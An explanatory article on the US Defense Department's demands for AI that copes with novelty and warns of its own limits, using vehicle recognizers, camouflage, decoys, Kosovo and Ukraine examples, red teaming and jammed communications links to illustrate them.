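# Why the Pentagon wanted AI that copes with surprise and reports its own limits

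## The two demands and the terms needed to follow them

Since about 2012 the US Department of Defense has asked for two properties that ordinary machine learning, which builds software by fitting it to examples, did not supply. One is acceptable behavior in the face of novelty, meaning a condition, object, rule or tactic that was absent from a system's training, design and testing. The other is a warning when a task lies beyond what the system can do in the present conditions. Both demands belong to the department's work on autonomy, the ability of a system to carry out a delegated function within set bounds without a person directing each step. An autonomous system may be a drone or an undersea vehicle, and it may equally be software that sorts images or plans supply routes. (The department has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

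Two bodies did much to formulate the demands. The Defense Science Board is a federal committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice on science and technology. Its reports make recommendations but do not state the Defense Department's official position. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, is the department's agency for high-risk research. It pays universities and companies to do the research, in programs that usually last a few years.

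The Defense Science Board examined autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and again four years later. In the later report, the Defense Science Board (2016) wanted machines that could handle situations neither designer nor operator had foreseen, and it wanted people to be able to tell whether a fielded system was still inside its "envelope of competence". DARPA ran a separate program for each demand, and both have ended. *SAIL-ON* aimed to develop systems that "act appropriately and effectively in novel situations", and *CAML* aimed to develop learning systems with knowledge of their own abilities and of the conditions in which those abilities apply.

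### A vehicle recognizer in the snow

A vehicle recognizer is a program that names the military vehicle in a photograph. Suppose its developers trained it on pictures of uncovered vehicles in dry, open terrain, and it did well in tests on similar pictures. Then the unit that uses it moves north in winter. There is snow on the ground and on the tanks, and enemy crews have draped camouflage netting over theirs. The recognizer's training pictures included these types of tank, but none with snow and netting on them.

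Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied-research institute, have tested something very close to the netting half of this story. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, a model that locates and names objects in an image, on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, a figure out of 100 that reflects how well it names each vehicle and draws a box around it. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles, 60.4 on vehicles under netting and 54.1 on vehicles covered in foliage. Most of the test pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles stayed plainly visible in them. The detector struggled to tell the types apart because most of them have a barrel, a turret and tracks, and the covering hid the details that distinguish them.

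*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), also from TNO, simulated snow by scattering small grey specks over pictures of 18 vehicle types, covering from none of the image to all of it. The researchers started from a general-purpose model that matches images to text and had no special training on these vehicles. It classified 55.6 percent of the clean pictures correctly, which rose to 88.0 percent after they trained its final layer on their vehicle pictures. Their robustness score, which is the average accuracy over all levels of snow divided by the accuracy on clean pictures, fell from 54.0 to 36.0 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy across all snow levels of about 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after it, so the training added 32 points on clean pictures but less than two on average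 in the simulated snow. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the specks are a crude stand-in for weather, the average includes levels of cover at which nobody could name the vehicle, and the researchers ran each test once, but the size of the gap is harder to dismiss.

The Pentagon has met the problem outside the laboratory. Project Maven, which it launched in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, trained its first models largely on footage from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, told The Wire China that models that were good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines. In Ukraine they could not recognize tanks, or objects in snow, and detection scores of 10 to 30 percent began to recover only after the vendors retrained the models on new imagery. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's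 AI War Machine*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, add that the command running the effort was pressing its vendors for new versions overnight. Manson's findings come from people involved and have no published test data behind them, but they are what one would expect from the TNO experiments.

### Why a classifier always has an answer

A trained classifier computes its output from an image using millions of adjustable numbers. Training feeds it an image, compares its output with the correct label, and shifts the numbers slightly so that the correct label would score higher next time. After enough repetitions, the classifier relies on whatever features separate the labels in the training images, without anyone having chosen them. If every howitzer in the training set has a long bare barrel against sand, the classifier may identify howitzers mostly by that pattern, which netting would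 hide.

The last step turns one raw score per class into percentages that add up to 100. A recognizer with the classes tank, howitzer and truck has no percentage for "something else", so it divides the full 100 percent among those three even when the image shows a combine harvester. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this as the rule for traditional classification, where every input must go into one of the trained classes.

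The percentages also discard information about how much a picture resembles anything in the training set. Suppose a clear photograph of a tank produces raw scores of 9 for tank, 5 for howitzer and 4 for truck. The usual conversion makes that 98 percent tank. Now suppose a lumpy white shape under a net produces 2, −2 and −3. Every raw score has dropped by seven, as might happen when little in the picture resembles any of the classes. The conversion depends only on the gaps between the scores, which have not changed, so the recognizer again reports 98 percent tank.

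An unfamiliar picture often brings the raw scores closer together and lowers the percentage, so the percentage has some use as a warning. It is least dependable when an unknown object closely resembles a known class, as one tracked vehicle with a turret resembles another, and this is when a commander would most want to rely on it. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports that even a measure designed specifically for uncertainty can fail in such cases.

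### Closed worlds, open worlds and shifted data

A closed world contains only the kinds of things the designers listed. Chess is one, because no new kind of piece ever appears. An open world can also contain kinds of things the designers didn't list. A battlefield is an open world, but the test set for a vehicle recognizer is usually a closed one, because the testers collect pictures of the same vehicle types that the developers trained on.

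One way to prepare a classifier for an open world is to give it an extra output. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), a paper on identifying drones by their radio signals, numbers the known types from 1 to N and uses an additional class, "unknown", for signals from any other type. "Unknown" is the right answer for a vehicle type that was missing from the training set. It is only a safe answer for the tank under the net, because the recognizer did learn that type of tank and the commander still needs it to answer "tank".

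Both situations are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) distinguish the arrival of new classes from a change in the known ones, and they note that most guarantees for detecting new classes depend on the known ones staying the same. Snow changes how every vehicle looks, so a method that flags whatever looks unfamiliar will flag the old tank along with the new one.

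### Four outcomes for one tank

The recognizer's answer for the netted tank can be right or wrong, and its confidence in that answer can be high or low. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Case | Output for the netted tank | What the commander does |
|---|---|---|
| Copes, with confidence to match | "Tank", 95 percent | Acts on the report, correctly |
| Copes, but reports doubt | "Tank", 40 percent | Orders a second look and loses some time |
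| Fails and warns | "Truck", 40 percent, or "unknown" | Orders a second look, which can catch the error |
| Fails with confidence | "Truck", 95 percent | Sees no reason to look again and plans for a truck |

The table has two dimensions because a recognizer can meet either demand without the other. Two recognizers might each name 60 of 100 netted vehicles correctly. One attaches low confidence to 35 of its 40 mistakes, and the other reports 95 percent confidence in every answer. They cope with netting equally well, but only the first gives a useful warning. A third recognizer, trained on winter pictures, might get 90 right and report 95 percent confidence in the ten it gets wrong. It copes far better than the other two but gives no warning of its mistakes. The Defense Science Board made the same distinction when it wrote that awareness of a change is "not sufficient" and that a machine must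 also adapt to it.

The two demands are separate but related. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) cites earlier work which found that classifiers with higher accuracy on the classes they know also tend to be better at rejecting unfamiliar ones. A developer who improves the recognizer may therefore gain some of the warning ability as well. The snow experiment is a reason not to count on too much of this, since higher accuracy on clean pictures brought almost no benefit under the specks.

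Most robustness experiments measure only whether the system copes. The fall from 86.6 to 60.4 under netting is one such measurement. Average precision penalizes a high-scoring mistake more than a low-scoring one, but it is a single number, so it can't show how many of the mistakes came with a warning.

A confident failure is the worst of the four for a commander, who has only the screen to go on, because it looks the same there as a success. Both show a label and a high number. When the system reports doubt, a scout or another sensor can take a second look, which takes a limited amount of time, but a confident mistake goes straight into the plan. If the system labels a tank as a truck, a patrol without anti-tank weapons may drive toward it. If it labels a farmer's truck as a tank, the truck becomes a target. Once a commander has found one confident failure, every other report of 95 percent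 is suspect, even the correct ones, because nothing on the screen tells them apart.

A detector can also be confidently wrong without producing a score. If it misses the netted tank altogether, it draws no box, and the screen shows an empty snowfield. Manson's account of the Maven models in the Philippines, which "couldn't recognize anything", suggests failures of this kind.

A recognizer that reported doubt about every picture would never be confidently wrong, but it would be useless. To meet the demand for a warning, it must report doubt about the pictures it is likely to get wrong and not about the others. How many needless warnings a commander can tolerate depends on the time available. An operator defending a ship against an incoming missile has no time for a second look, so a needless warning may do as much harm as a mistake.

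### The envelope and the person watching

The Board uses "envelope of competence" to mean the conditions in which a system performs reliably. For the recognizer, dry ground and bare vehicles lie inside the envelope, and snow with netting lies outside. The envelope can include conditions missing from the training set, because some unfamiliar conditions do little harm. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface texture more than its outline, lowered the detector's performance by only about 11 points, although the detector had never trained on it.

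It is also hard to tell during use when a system is near the edge of its envelope. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested one classifier on images of vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third, a difference they attributed to video quality. They could measure accuracy because they had labeled all 289 images by hand, which nobody does for a live feed. An operator who had used the classifier only on the first two videos would have had little reason to expect such low accuracy on the third.

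Developers can widen an envelope. Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to paint camouflage onto some of their training pictures, and the score under netting rose from 60.4 to 74.8 with no loss on uncovered vehicles. The same editing did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, where the average score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, a change within the scatter between training runs. They think the editing software had been trained on too few examples of that material to imitate it. The method works for surprises that somebody has already imagined and can draw, which are no longer novelty in the Pentagon's sense. The Pentagon wanted a system that behaves decently the first time it encounters netting, before anyone has added netting to its training pictures.

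What happens after a warning, or without one, depends on the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so an armed drone carrying the recognizer proposes a target but doesn't strike until the operator authorizes it. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can intervene, so the drone strikes unless the operator stops it. The Defense Science Board uses these terms to explain the weapon categories in Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive also has a category for weapons that, once switched on, select and engage targets without human intervention.

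A confident failure affects the two operators differently. The operator in the loop must at least look at the picture before approving, though a net that fooled the recognizer may also fool a tired person. The operator on the loop may be supervising a dozen drones, and a low score would draw attention to one of them. If the recognizer is wrong but reports 95 percent, that drone doesn't stand out from the others, and it continues.

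## Adversaries who create surprise and deceive sensors

When DARPA announced SAIL-ON in *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), it listed an adversary's surprise actions alongside changing weather and unfamiliar terrain as things that troops commonly face and AI systems adapt to badly. The list includes both natural changes, such as snow, and deliberate ones, such as a net that a crew hangs over a tank to hide it. Both are new to a vehicle recognizer trained on bare vehicles in dry country.

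Natural and adversarial surprises call for different engineering because an opponent adapts to a recognizer's weaknesses and the weather does not. An opponent who notices that netting defeats a recognizer will use more of it, and will look for something else once the developers have trained the recognizer on nets.

### Average error and worst-case error

Developers usually report how often a recognizer errs on average. To write that down, let c stand for a condition, such as bare vehicles or vehicles under netting. Let p(c) be the share of the test pictures that show condition c, and e(c) the share of those pictures that the recognizer gets wrong. The average error A is then

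A = Σ p(c) × e(c)

where Σ means adding up over all the conditions in the test. The worst-case error W ignores the shares:

W = the largest e(c) for any c in S

where S is the set of conditions that the opponent can produce. Some invented numbers show how far apart A and W can be.

| Condition | Share of test pictures, p(c) | Error, e(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare vehicles | 90 percent | 5 percent |
| Vehicles under netting | 9 percent | 20 percent |
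| Vehicles in striped paint | 1 percent | 60 percent |

The average error is 4.5 + 1.8 + 0.6, or 6.9 percent, and the worst-case error is 60 percent. A developer who reports 6.9 percent is describing the test accurately. In the field, however, the opponent sets the shares, and if every truck has stripes, the average error is also 60 percent.

Suppose the developers add striped trucks to the training set and cut the error on them to 10 percent. The average error falls only from 6.9 to 6.4 percent. The largest error in the table drops from 60 to 20 percent, which would be an excellent result if the opponent were limited to the three rows. But the opponent switches to swirls, and the error on those is 55 percent, which nobody had measured because nobody had a picture of a truck in swirls. This is the practical problem with W, since a test can show that it is at least a certain size but can never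 rule out a larger value.

W can also exaggerate the danger. The opponent does not have the table and must learn the recognizer's weak spots by seeing which trucks survive, which takes time and means losing some trucks. Stripes that confuse software may also make a truck easier for a person to spot. The error a force suffers will usually lie between A and W, and will probably be closer to W the longer the opponent has had to learn.

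A recognizer loose enough to report a truck under any paint or other disguise might bring W down, but it will also report trucks that aren't there, and an opponent can exploit those false reports too. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, in June 2026 that if you train the software on military buses, you don't want it to extend the detection to school buses.

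### Four ways to produce a bad condition

The simplest way for an adversary to create surprise is to use a new tactic or a new piece of equipment. US forces faced this for years with roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. When coalition troops jammed the radio triggers, the bomb makers switched to wires and pressure plates. Bomb squads sent robots ahead, and the bomb makers found ways to stop them. A photograph printed by the Defense Science Board in 2012 shows a bomb technician in a protective suit walking up to inspect a culvert, where somebody had dropped a cement block to keep robots out. The photograph comes without figures, and robots of that period were remote-controlled, so it is not evidence about machine learning. It does show that a countermeasure can be as cheap as a cement block, which here forced a technician to do the dangerous inspection meant for a robot.

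Camouflage and decoys change the picture that reaches the sensor. Camouflage makes a recognizer miss a real vehicle, while a decoy makes it report one that does not exist. Both methods can be crude. In 2023, images appeared of Russian aircraft with tires on their wings. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called this a classic unclassified example of concealment. According to RFE/RL, she said many computer-vision models had trouble recognizing a plane with tires on it. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

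Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that passes for a true one, so it is harder to notice than jamming, which drowns out the true signal. A drone that accepts a false satellite position could identify every vehicle below it correctly but report each one in the wrong place, and its recognizer's confidence scores would not reveal the error.

An opponent can also corrupt what a system learns from. The Defense Science Board warned in 2016 that some autonomous systems would adjust their own estimates in the field, such as how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. It said an adversary could "mis-train" them by staging misleading circumstances. For example, if enemy troops park dummy launchers in one valley for a month, a system that learns from the results will rate launchers there as probably fake, and the troops can then move real ones in.

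The mis-training problem complicates the Pentagon's demand for AI that copes with surprise. A system can cope with novelty by learning from it on the spot, and DARPA wanted SAIL-ON to produce systems that could do so without retraining on a large data set. But a system that needs fewer examples to change its behavior is easier to mis-train, because an opponent has to stage fewer of them. A recognizer that stays fixed after training avoids this danger but cannot adapt until its developers retrain it, and some of the new training pictures may show scenes that the opponent arranged.

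### What a flag is worth when there are decoys

Decoys can make most of a recognizer's flags wrong even when it detects real targets as often as before. Suppose a recognizer flags 90 percent of real missile launchers and 10 percent of decoys in an area with 100 launchers. With one decoy per launcher, it flags 90 launchers and 10 decoys, so 90 percent of its flags are right. If the opponent then builds nine decoys per launcher and improves them until the recognizer flags 60 percent of them, it still flags 90 launchers but also flags 540 decoys. Only about 14 percent of its 630 flags are then right.

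In general, if h is the share of launchers that the recognizer flags, k the share of decoys that it flags, and d the number of decoys per launcher,

share of flags that are right = h / (h + d × k)

The intermediate cases show how much of the fall comes from the number of decoys and how much from their quality.

| Decoys per launcher (d) | Share of decoys flagged (k) | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flags that are right |
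|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 90 | 10 | 90 percent |
| 9 | 10 percent | 90 | 90 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 60 percent | 90 | 60 | 60 percent |
| 9 | 60 percent | 90 | 540 | 14 percent |

If an adversary uses more decoys or better decoys, but not both, a flag is still at least as likely to be right as wrong. Doing both makes a flag six times as likely to be wrong as right, because d and k are multiplied. A force that fired one missile at every flag would use about 1.1 missiles per launcher in the first row and seven in the last.

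The recognizer finds 90 percent of the launchers in every row, so a test that measured only that rate would show no decline. Suppose the recognizer attaches 90 percent confidence to every flag. In the first row, that confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches how often the recognizer is right. In the last row, the stated probability is 76 points too high, although the software is unchanged. How much a confidence score can be trusted depends on the mix of real and fake objects in the area, which the opponent controls.

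A system that counts flags over a whole area could still report that the number had jumped from 100 to 630, which no single picture would show. It could not determine whether more decoys or more launchers caused the jump.

Nine decoys per launcher is a high assumption. *Russia Deploys 40% Decoy Drones to Exhaust Ukrainian Air Defenses*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet United24 Media, cites Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian air force, who put decoys without warheads at about 40 percent of the drones in recent Russian attacks. That makes two decoys for every three armed drones. These decoys are meant to wear out air defenses, so the figure is weak evidence about decoys on the ground. Price would not rule out a higher ratio there. Some inflatable Chinese copies of fighter aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate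 y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Telegraph. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London, adds that decoys are far easier to make than the equipment they imitate, so factories can produce them in quantity.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's air war over Kosovo is a familiar example of cheap deception defeating expensive sensors. Fisk (1999) reported in *Liberation Of Kosovo* that NATO officers had counted 250 undamaged tanks leaving the province in the first stage of the Serbian withdrawal alone. The article's headline mentioned fake guns and painted roads.

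That July NATO sent a team of 35 to find out what its aircraft had hit. They visited 429 places and examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to The Independent, the team confirmed 26 wrecks on site, and several sources supported another 67 hits. Of the rest, 19 were duplicate reports, nine were decoys and 60 were strikes that nobody could confirm.

Decoys accounted for nine of the 181 reports, or 5 percent, far fewer than the legend suggests. Excluding duplicates and unconfirmed cases, 93 of the remaining 102 strikes, or 91 percent, hit real vehicles, about the same share as in the first row of the decoy table. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, that share would fall to 57 percent. The 67 hits without a wreck are also open to dispute. General John Corley, who led the assessment, argued that armies clear damaged equipment off the battlefield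 as a matter of doctrine. Newsweek alleged in May 2000 that Air Force investigators had suppressed a report and inflated the successes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) answered that Newsweek had obtained only a working draft of one part of the findings.

The Kosovo record does not settle how well the decoys worked, and it gives no figure for how many the Serbs put out. Hiding real vehicles under trees and in villages may well have mattered more. Cloud also helped the Serbs, covering at least half the sky for 72 percent of the campaign. The decoys fooled pilots and controllers, who were mostly looking from medium altitude, so the case is evidence about deception in general and applies only by analogy to software that learned from examples.

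### Ukraine, 2025 and 2026

Drones in the war in Ukraine have used AI, though less of it than the phrase "AI drones" suggests. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, described drones that could memorize the image of a target, lock on and keep following it after losing the operator's signal. They could not distinguish targets on their own, so a person watching a video feed still had to choose the target, and a decoy had to fool that person.

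Software did help with the search. Euromaidan Press's *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1323* reported in October 2025 that AI in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system, detected enemy equipment in 2.2 seconds on average, with 70 percent accuracy for unique units. The 70 percent figure cannot go into the decoy formula, which needs separate rates for real equipment and decoys. The article also reported that DELTA had verified 130,000 Russian targets in two months, or more than 2,000 a day, which leaves little time for a second look at each.

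Meanwhile, the decoys were improving. Early ones were inflatables or wooden replicas. By September 2025, according to *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025), published by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian-US defense group, some stood on moving robotic platforms, had solar-powered heaters in their gun barrels and used smoke launchers to imitate firing. That month, Russian sources released footage of a strike drone hitting a fake M777 howitzer. The institute judged that fully automating decoy recognition remained "out of reach" and that people were still decisive.

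People make mistakes too. In January 2026 a strike drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hit a mock-up of an F-16 fighter at an airfield about 200 kilometers behind the front. *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026), an article in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, notes that the drone's own video plainly showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. The article mentions no recognition software, so the mistake was presumably human.

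In June 2026, Russian trucks appeared in zebra stripes while Ukraine was hunting supply vehicles up to 200 kilometers from the front, partly with US-made Hornet drones that cost a reported $6,000 each. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes push a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the images the image classifier trained on. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers would have to retrain on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint. Pictures of a truck in black-and-white swirls were already circulating. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense-innovation program, confirmed that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that his side kept adapting.

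If repainting takes less time than collecting pictures and retraining, the recognizer never catches up. How much that matters depends on whether the stripes work, and the reports document the paint without measuring its effect. Humphreys and De Cubber reasoned from how classifiers learn. A Russian military channel thought the stripes were unlikely to affect the algorithms in current attack drones, according to *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), which Charter 97 reposted from The Moscow Times. Humphreys' laboratory noted in July, in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), that remote operators still flew the drones, and Brave1 maintains that a human authorizes every strike.

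By November the Russians had moved on to imitation soldiers. They put uniformed mannequins and dummy machine guns in pickup trucks along the roads of occupied territory, to look like the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN, in *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026), relays a report that the mannequins are probably meant to fool Hornet-2 drones, which Russian military bloggers describe as able to identify targets by themselves. It adds that there are no reliable data on whether the tactic works. Berliner Zeitung, in *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* (2026), traced the story to a twelve-second video on a Ukrainian Telegram channel, which had only guessed at the purpose. Ukraine builds decoys as well, and the steelmaker Metinvest had delivered 250 replica guns and radars to the Ukrainian forces by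 August 2023.

### Silent alarms and false ones

Painting stripes on a truck defeats a recognizer that has no way to report doubt, so the Pentagon's second demand, the warning, ought to help against this kind of deception. If the software reports an unfamiliar object, the operator looks, and Humphreys says that a person can easily see through the disguise. The stripes might even make the truck easier for such software to flag, because few civilian trucks look like that.

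An inflatable launcher is much harder to catch. Many novelty detectors score each picture by its distance from the training pictures and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The more closely a decoy resembles a real launcher, the lower its score and the less likely the alarm. In the extreme case, a real launcher could have produced the same picture, and no confidence estimate that uses only that picture can tell which one it shows. A classifier that reported high confidence in "launcher" would not be malfunctioning, since nearly every training picture of that sort did show a launcher.

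The designer can lower the threshold so that smaller differences raise the alarm. That might catch an F-16 with drooping wings, but it would also raise the alarm for real launchers covered in mud or seen from an odd angle. An opponent may want these needless alarms.

In a 2016 passage on cyber security, the Defense Science Board listed the desire for fail-safe and return-to-base modes among the weaknesses an adversary might exploit. It listed a system that aborts its task and returns to base among the results of a successful attack. A rule that makes a drone turn back whenever its inputs look strange protects it in a snowstorm, but also lets an opponent stop its mission by supplying strange inputs.

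Adversaries can also provoke doubt in people. United24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*, which profiles Viktor Talanov, a designer of inflatable launchers, argues that even when a drone operator correctly suspects a decoy, "the uncertainty itself becomes a weapon". El Español likewise says one aim of the Russian decoys is to make Ukraine use intelligence resources to verify each target. In the launcher example, if an analyst needs five minutes per flag, checking 100 flags takes a little over eight hours and checking 630 takes more than fifty, which gives a real launcher time to move far away.

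A system that never reports doubt would still not be safer, because it would send the force's missiles at all 630 flags, and 540 of them would hit rubber decoys. But these problems do weaken the argument that machines should report their limits because opponents deceive. A warning is useful against disguises that look odd, but a good copy may never trigger one. If the system's fallback is simply to stop, the opponent can also make it stop at will.

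### Several sensors and red teams

An obvious way to check a convincing image is to collect a different kind of evidence. The Ukrainian publication Defense Express, cited in United24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, says paint does not change what a thermal camera records. RUSI is more guarded in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), saying the camouflage's effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint itself reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

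Suppose the force in the launcher example adds a thermal camera that flags 90 percent of launchers and 10 percent of decoys, and acts only when both cameras flag a target. If the cameras' errors are unrelated, both will flag 81 of the 100 launchers. They will also both flag 54 of the 900 good decoys, because 60 percent fool the ordinary camera and a tenth of those fool the thermal one too. That makes 81 of 135 flags correct, or 60 percent, up from 14 percent with the ordinary camera alone. But the force will miss nine launchers that the ordinary camera would have found.

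The opponent's next step is to heat the decoys. If 60 percent of them then fool the thermal camera as well, and the two cameras' errors remain unrelated, the share of correct flags drops to 20 percent. If the same decoys fool both cameras, the share drops to 13 percent, slightly worse than with one camera. Chinese manufacturers already advertise decoys that imitate heat and radio signatures, though these are sales claims. However, each extra signature makes a decoy more expensive, and a decoy that costs as much as a missile is much less useful.

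Watching a launcher over time also provides evidence, since one that never moves or fires is suspect. Snake Island Institute lists behavior analysis and database checks among the Ukrainian responses to decoys. The decoys that move and emit smoke seem designed to defeat behavior analysis.

The Board recommended in 2016 that developers counter spoofing by planning for changing sources of positioning data, giving systems "reality checks" on their sensor inputs, and building in self-monitoring that compares readings with a baseline and alerts the operator. If a drone's satellite position jumps several kilometers in a second while its motion sensors register steady flight, one of the readings must be wrong, and the drone can report this even if it has never encountered the trick before. This kind of self-assessment is harder to fool than a novelty score because the opponent has to fake several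 readings that agree with one another, but it doesn't work for a drone with a single sensor.

The Board's other main reply was red teaming, in which an independent group attacks its own side's system as an adversary would. It wanted red teams at every stage, from the first concept to use in the field, with simulations of electronic warfare and sensor spoofing early on, when designers can still easily drop a bad idea. In the earlier notation, a red team searches for the condition with the largest e(c). Unlike an ordinary test set, whose conditions are fixed in advance, a red team can choose conditions after seeing how the system behaves, as the enemy will.

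The habit was not well established. In 2012 the Board had observed that most US experience with unmanned systems came from benign environments in which nobody challenged American control of the air, and it urged the intelligence agencies to bring adversaries' capabilities into war games and exercises. Five years later, *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study for the research organization CNA, found that existing test methods made no allowance for adversaries who adapt, even though the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required the weapons to function "against adaptive adversaries". A red team can find only the tricks its members think of, so its worst result is still a lower bound on W. The Board expected some vulnerabilities to be discovered only after a system was in use.

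## Operating when communications are jammed or lost

An opponent may be able to cut a drone off from the person watching its pictures, even if it cannot fool the drone's camera. In 2012 the Defense Science Board described crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada using satellite links to fly aircraft up to 7,000 miles away. According to DARPA's web page for its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program, most unmanned aircraft at the time needed continuous control by a pilot and a sensor operator, with numerous analysts supporting them over data links.

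### What passes over the link

Suppose such an aircraft is watching a road for missile launchers. Its camera sends pictures to a ground station, where a person looks at them and decides, say, to follow one truck. The ground station sends a command back, and the aircraft turns. This cycle repeats throughout the mission.

To jam a drone's video, an opponent has to overpower the signal where the ground station or satellite receives it. Commands are often easier to jam because the drone receives them over the opponent's territory. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if the operator is 20 kilometers from a small drone and a jammer of equal power is 2 kilometers from it, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times as strong as the operator's. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes can offset some of this advantage. For a while, an operator may still see clear video from a drone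 that no longer responds to commands.

Delay makes the operator's decision out of date. Many communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometers up. The pictures travel up and back down, and so does the command, for a total of 144,000 kilometers, which takes nearly half a second at the speed of light. Processing adds more delay. If the whole cycle takes two seconds, a truck driving at 54 kilometers an hour moves 30 meters in that time. The Board thought in 2012 that remotely operated vehicles were especially vulnerable when a mission needed replanning, since delays and interruptions slowed an already slow process. It also pointed out that an enemy could shut down US drones without jamming, by outbidding the United States for commercial satellite capacity.

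A force may choose radio silence because a transmission can reveal the sender's position even if the opponent can't decrypt it. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) includes a plan for a minefield of unmanned torpedoes that might wait for a signal before going active. The Board suggested disguising the signal as the noise of local ships or sea animals. Such a signal can activate the minefield, but it leaves little room for exchanging information about an unusual ship.

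Hills block radio signals to low-flying drones, and seawater blocks nearly all radio. Sound carries well underwater but travels at only about 1,500 meters a second, so a vehicle 10 kilometers away would wait at least 13 seconds for a reply. Acoustic links also carry far less data than radio. The undersea vehicles the Board described in 2012 collected data throughout a mission and delivered it after their crews recovered them. The Board concluded that the physical limits of the sea were "essentially mandating greater autonomy".

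A *contested* link is one that an opponent is trying to disrupt, though it may still work perfectly. A *degraded* link carries less data than it should, or carries it late or with gaps, whatever the cause. A *denied* link carries nothing in the time available, which depends on the task. A ten-minute outage hardly matters to a vehicle mapping the seabed, but it effectively leaves a drone without an operator if the drone has to choose between two moving trucks.

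### Moving the decision on board

When a link is degraded, software on the drone has to select what to send. If a camera produces 10 megabits a second and jamming cuts the link to 0.1, only 1 percent of the data gets through. The Board noted in 2016 that even without jamming, networks could not carry everything from the newest wide-area cameras. It recommended an $80 million, three-year program to equip a drone the size of a business jet with software to pick out the important information and transmit it. The goal was a better than 90 percent chance that the target would be in what was sent.

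A system that just met this goal could leave out nearly one target in ten, and testers can measure the rate only for the kinds of target they thought to include. If the recognizer mistakes a tank under camouflage netting for a bush, the drone may never send the picture, and the operator would have no chance to notice the error even with a working link.

The effect of a jammed link depends on the person's role. A drone with a human in the loop cannot strike without approval, so jamming effectively disarms it. With a human on the loop, the drone can strike unless someone intervenes, so it continues without supervision unless its designers have programmed it to stop. Directive 3000.09 therefore has a rule on lost links. The Board's 2016 proposal described 10 to 40 medium-sized drones supporting small ground units, dividing up the work among themselves and exchanging data with whichever neighbors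 were in range. Contact with people would be useful when available, but required "only when lethal force is a factor".

The operator also notices when something is odd, a job that nobody designed into the system. The Board observed that in the civilian economy, a company can automate the easy parts of a task and leave the hard parts to people. In a contested environment, it may be difficult or impossible for people to make up for the machine's limitations. Jamming can cut off the person who would have dealt with a surprise, which is a good reason for the Pentagon to want machines that can cope with one.

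Losing the link doesn't always create a need for on-board judgment. Cruise missiles have flown to fixed targets for decades by following stored routes. A bridge will still be where the planners saw it, but a mobile launcher may have driven off, and new air defenses may have arrived. The need for such judgment depends on how much can change between the last instruction and the end of the mission. DARPA designed CODE for "highly mobile" targets on land and at sea, where a stored plan can go out of date quickly.

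### DARPA's flights without communications or GPS

CODE was software meant to let one mission commander supervise a group of existing drones, instead of each aircraft needing its own crew. Each drone would continually assess its own condition and surroundings, and the group would recommend actions for the commander to approve or reject. If contact failed, the drones would keep following the commander's plan and coordinate over their own radio network. Previously, according to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost contact with its operators went back to its last programmed mission.

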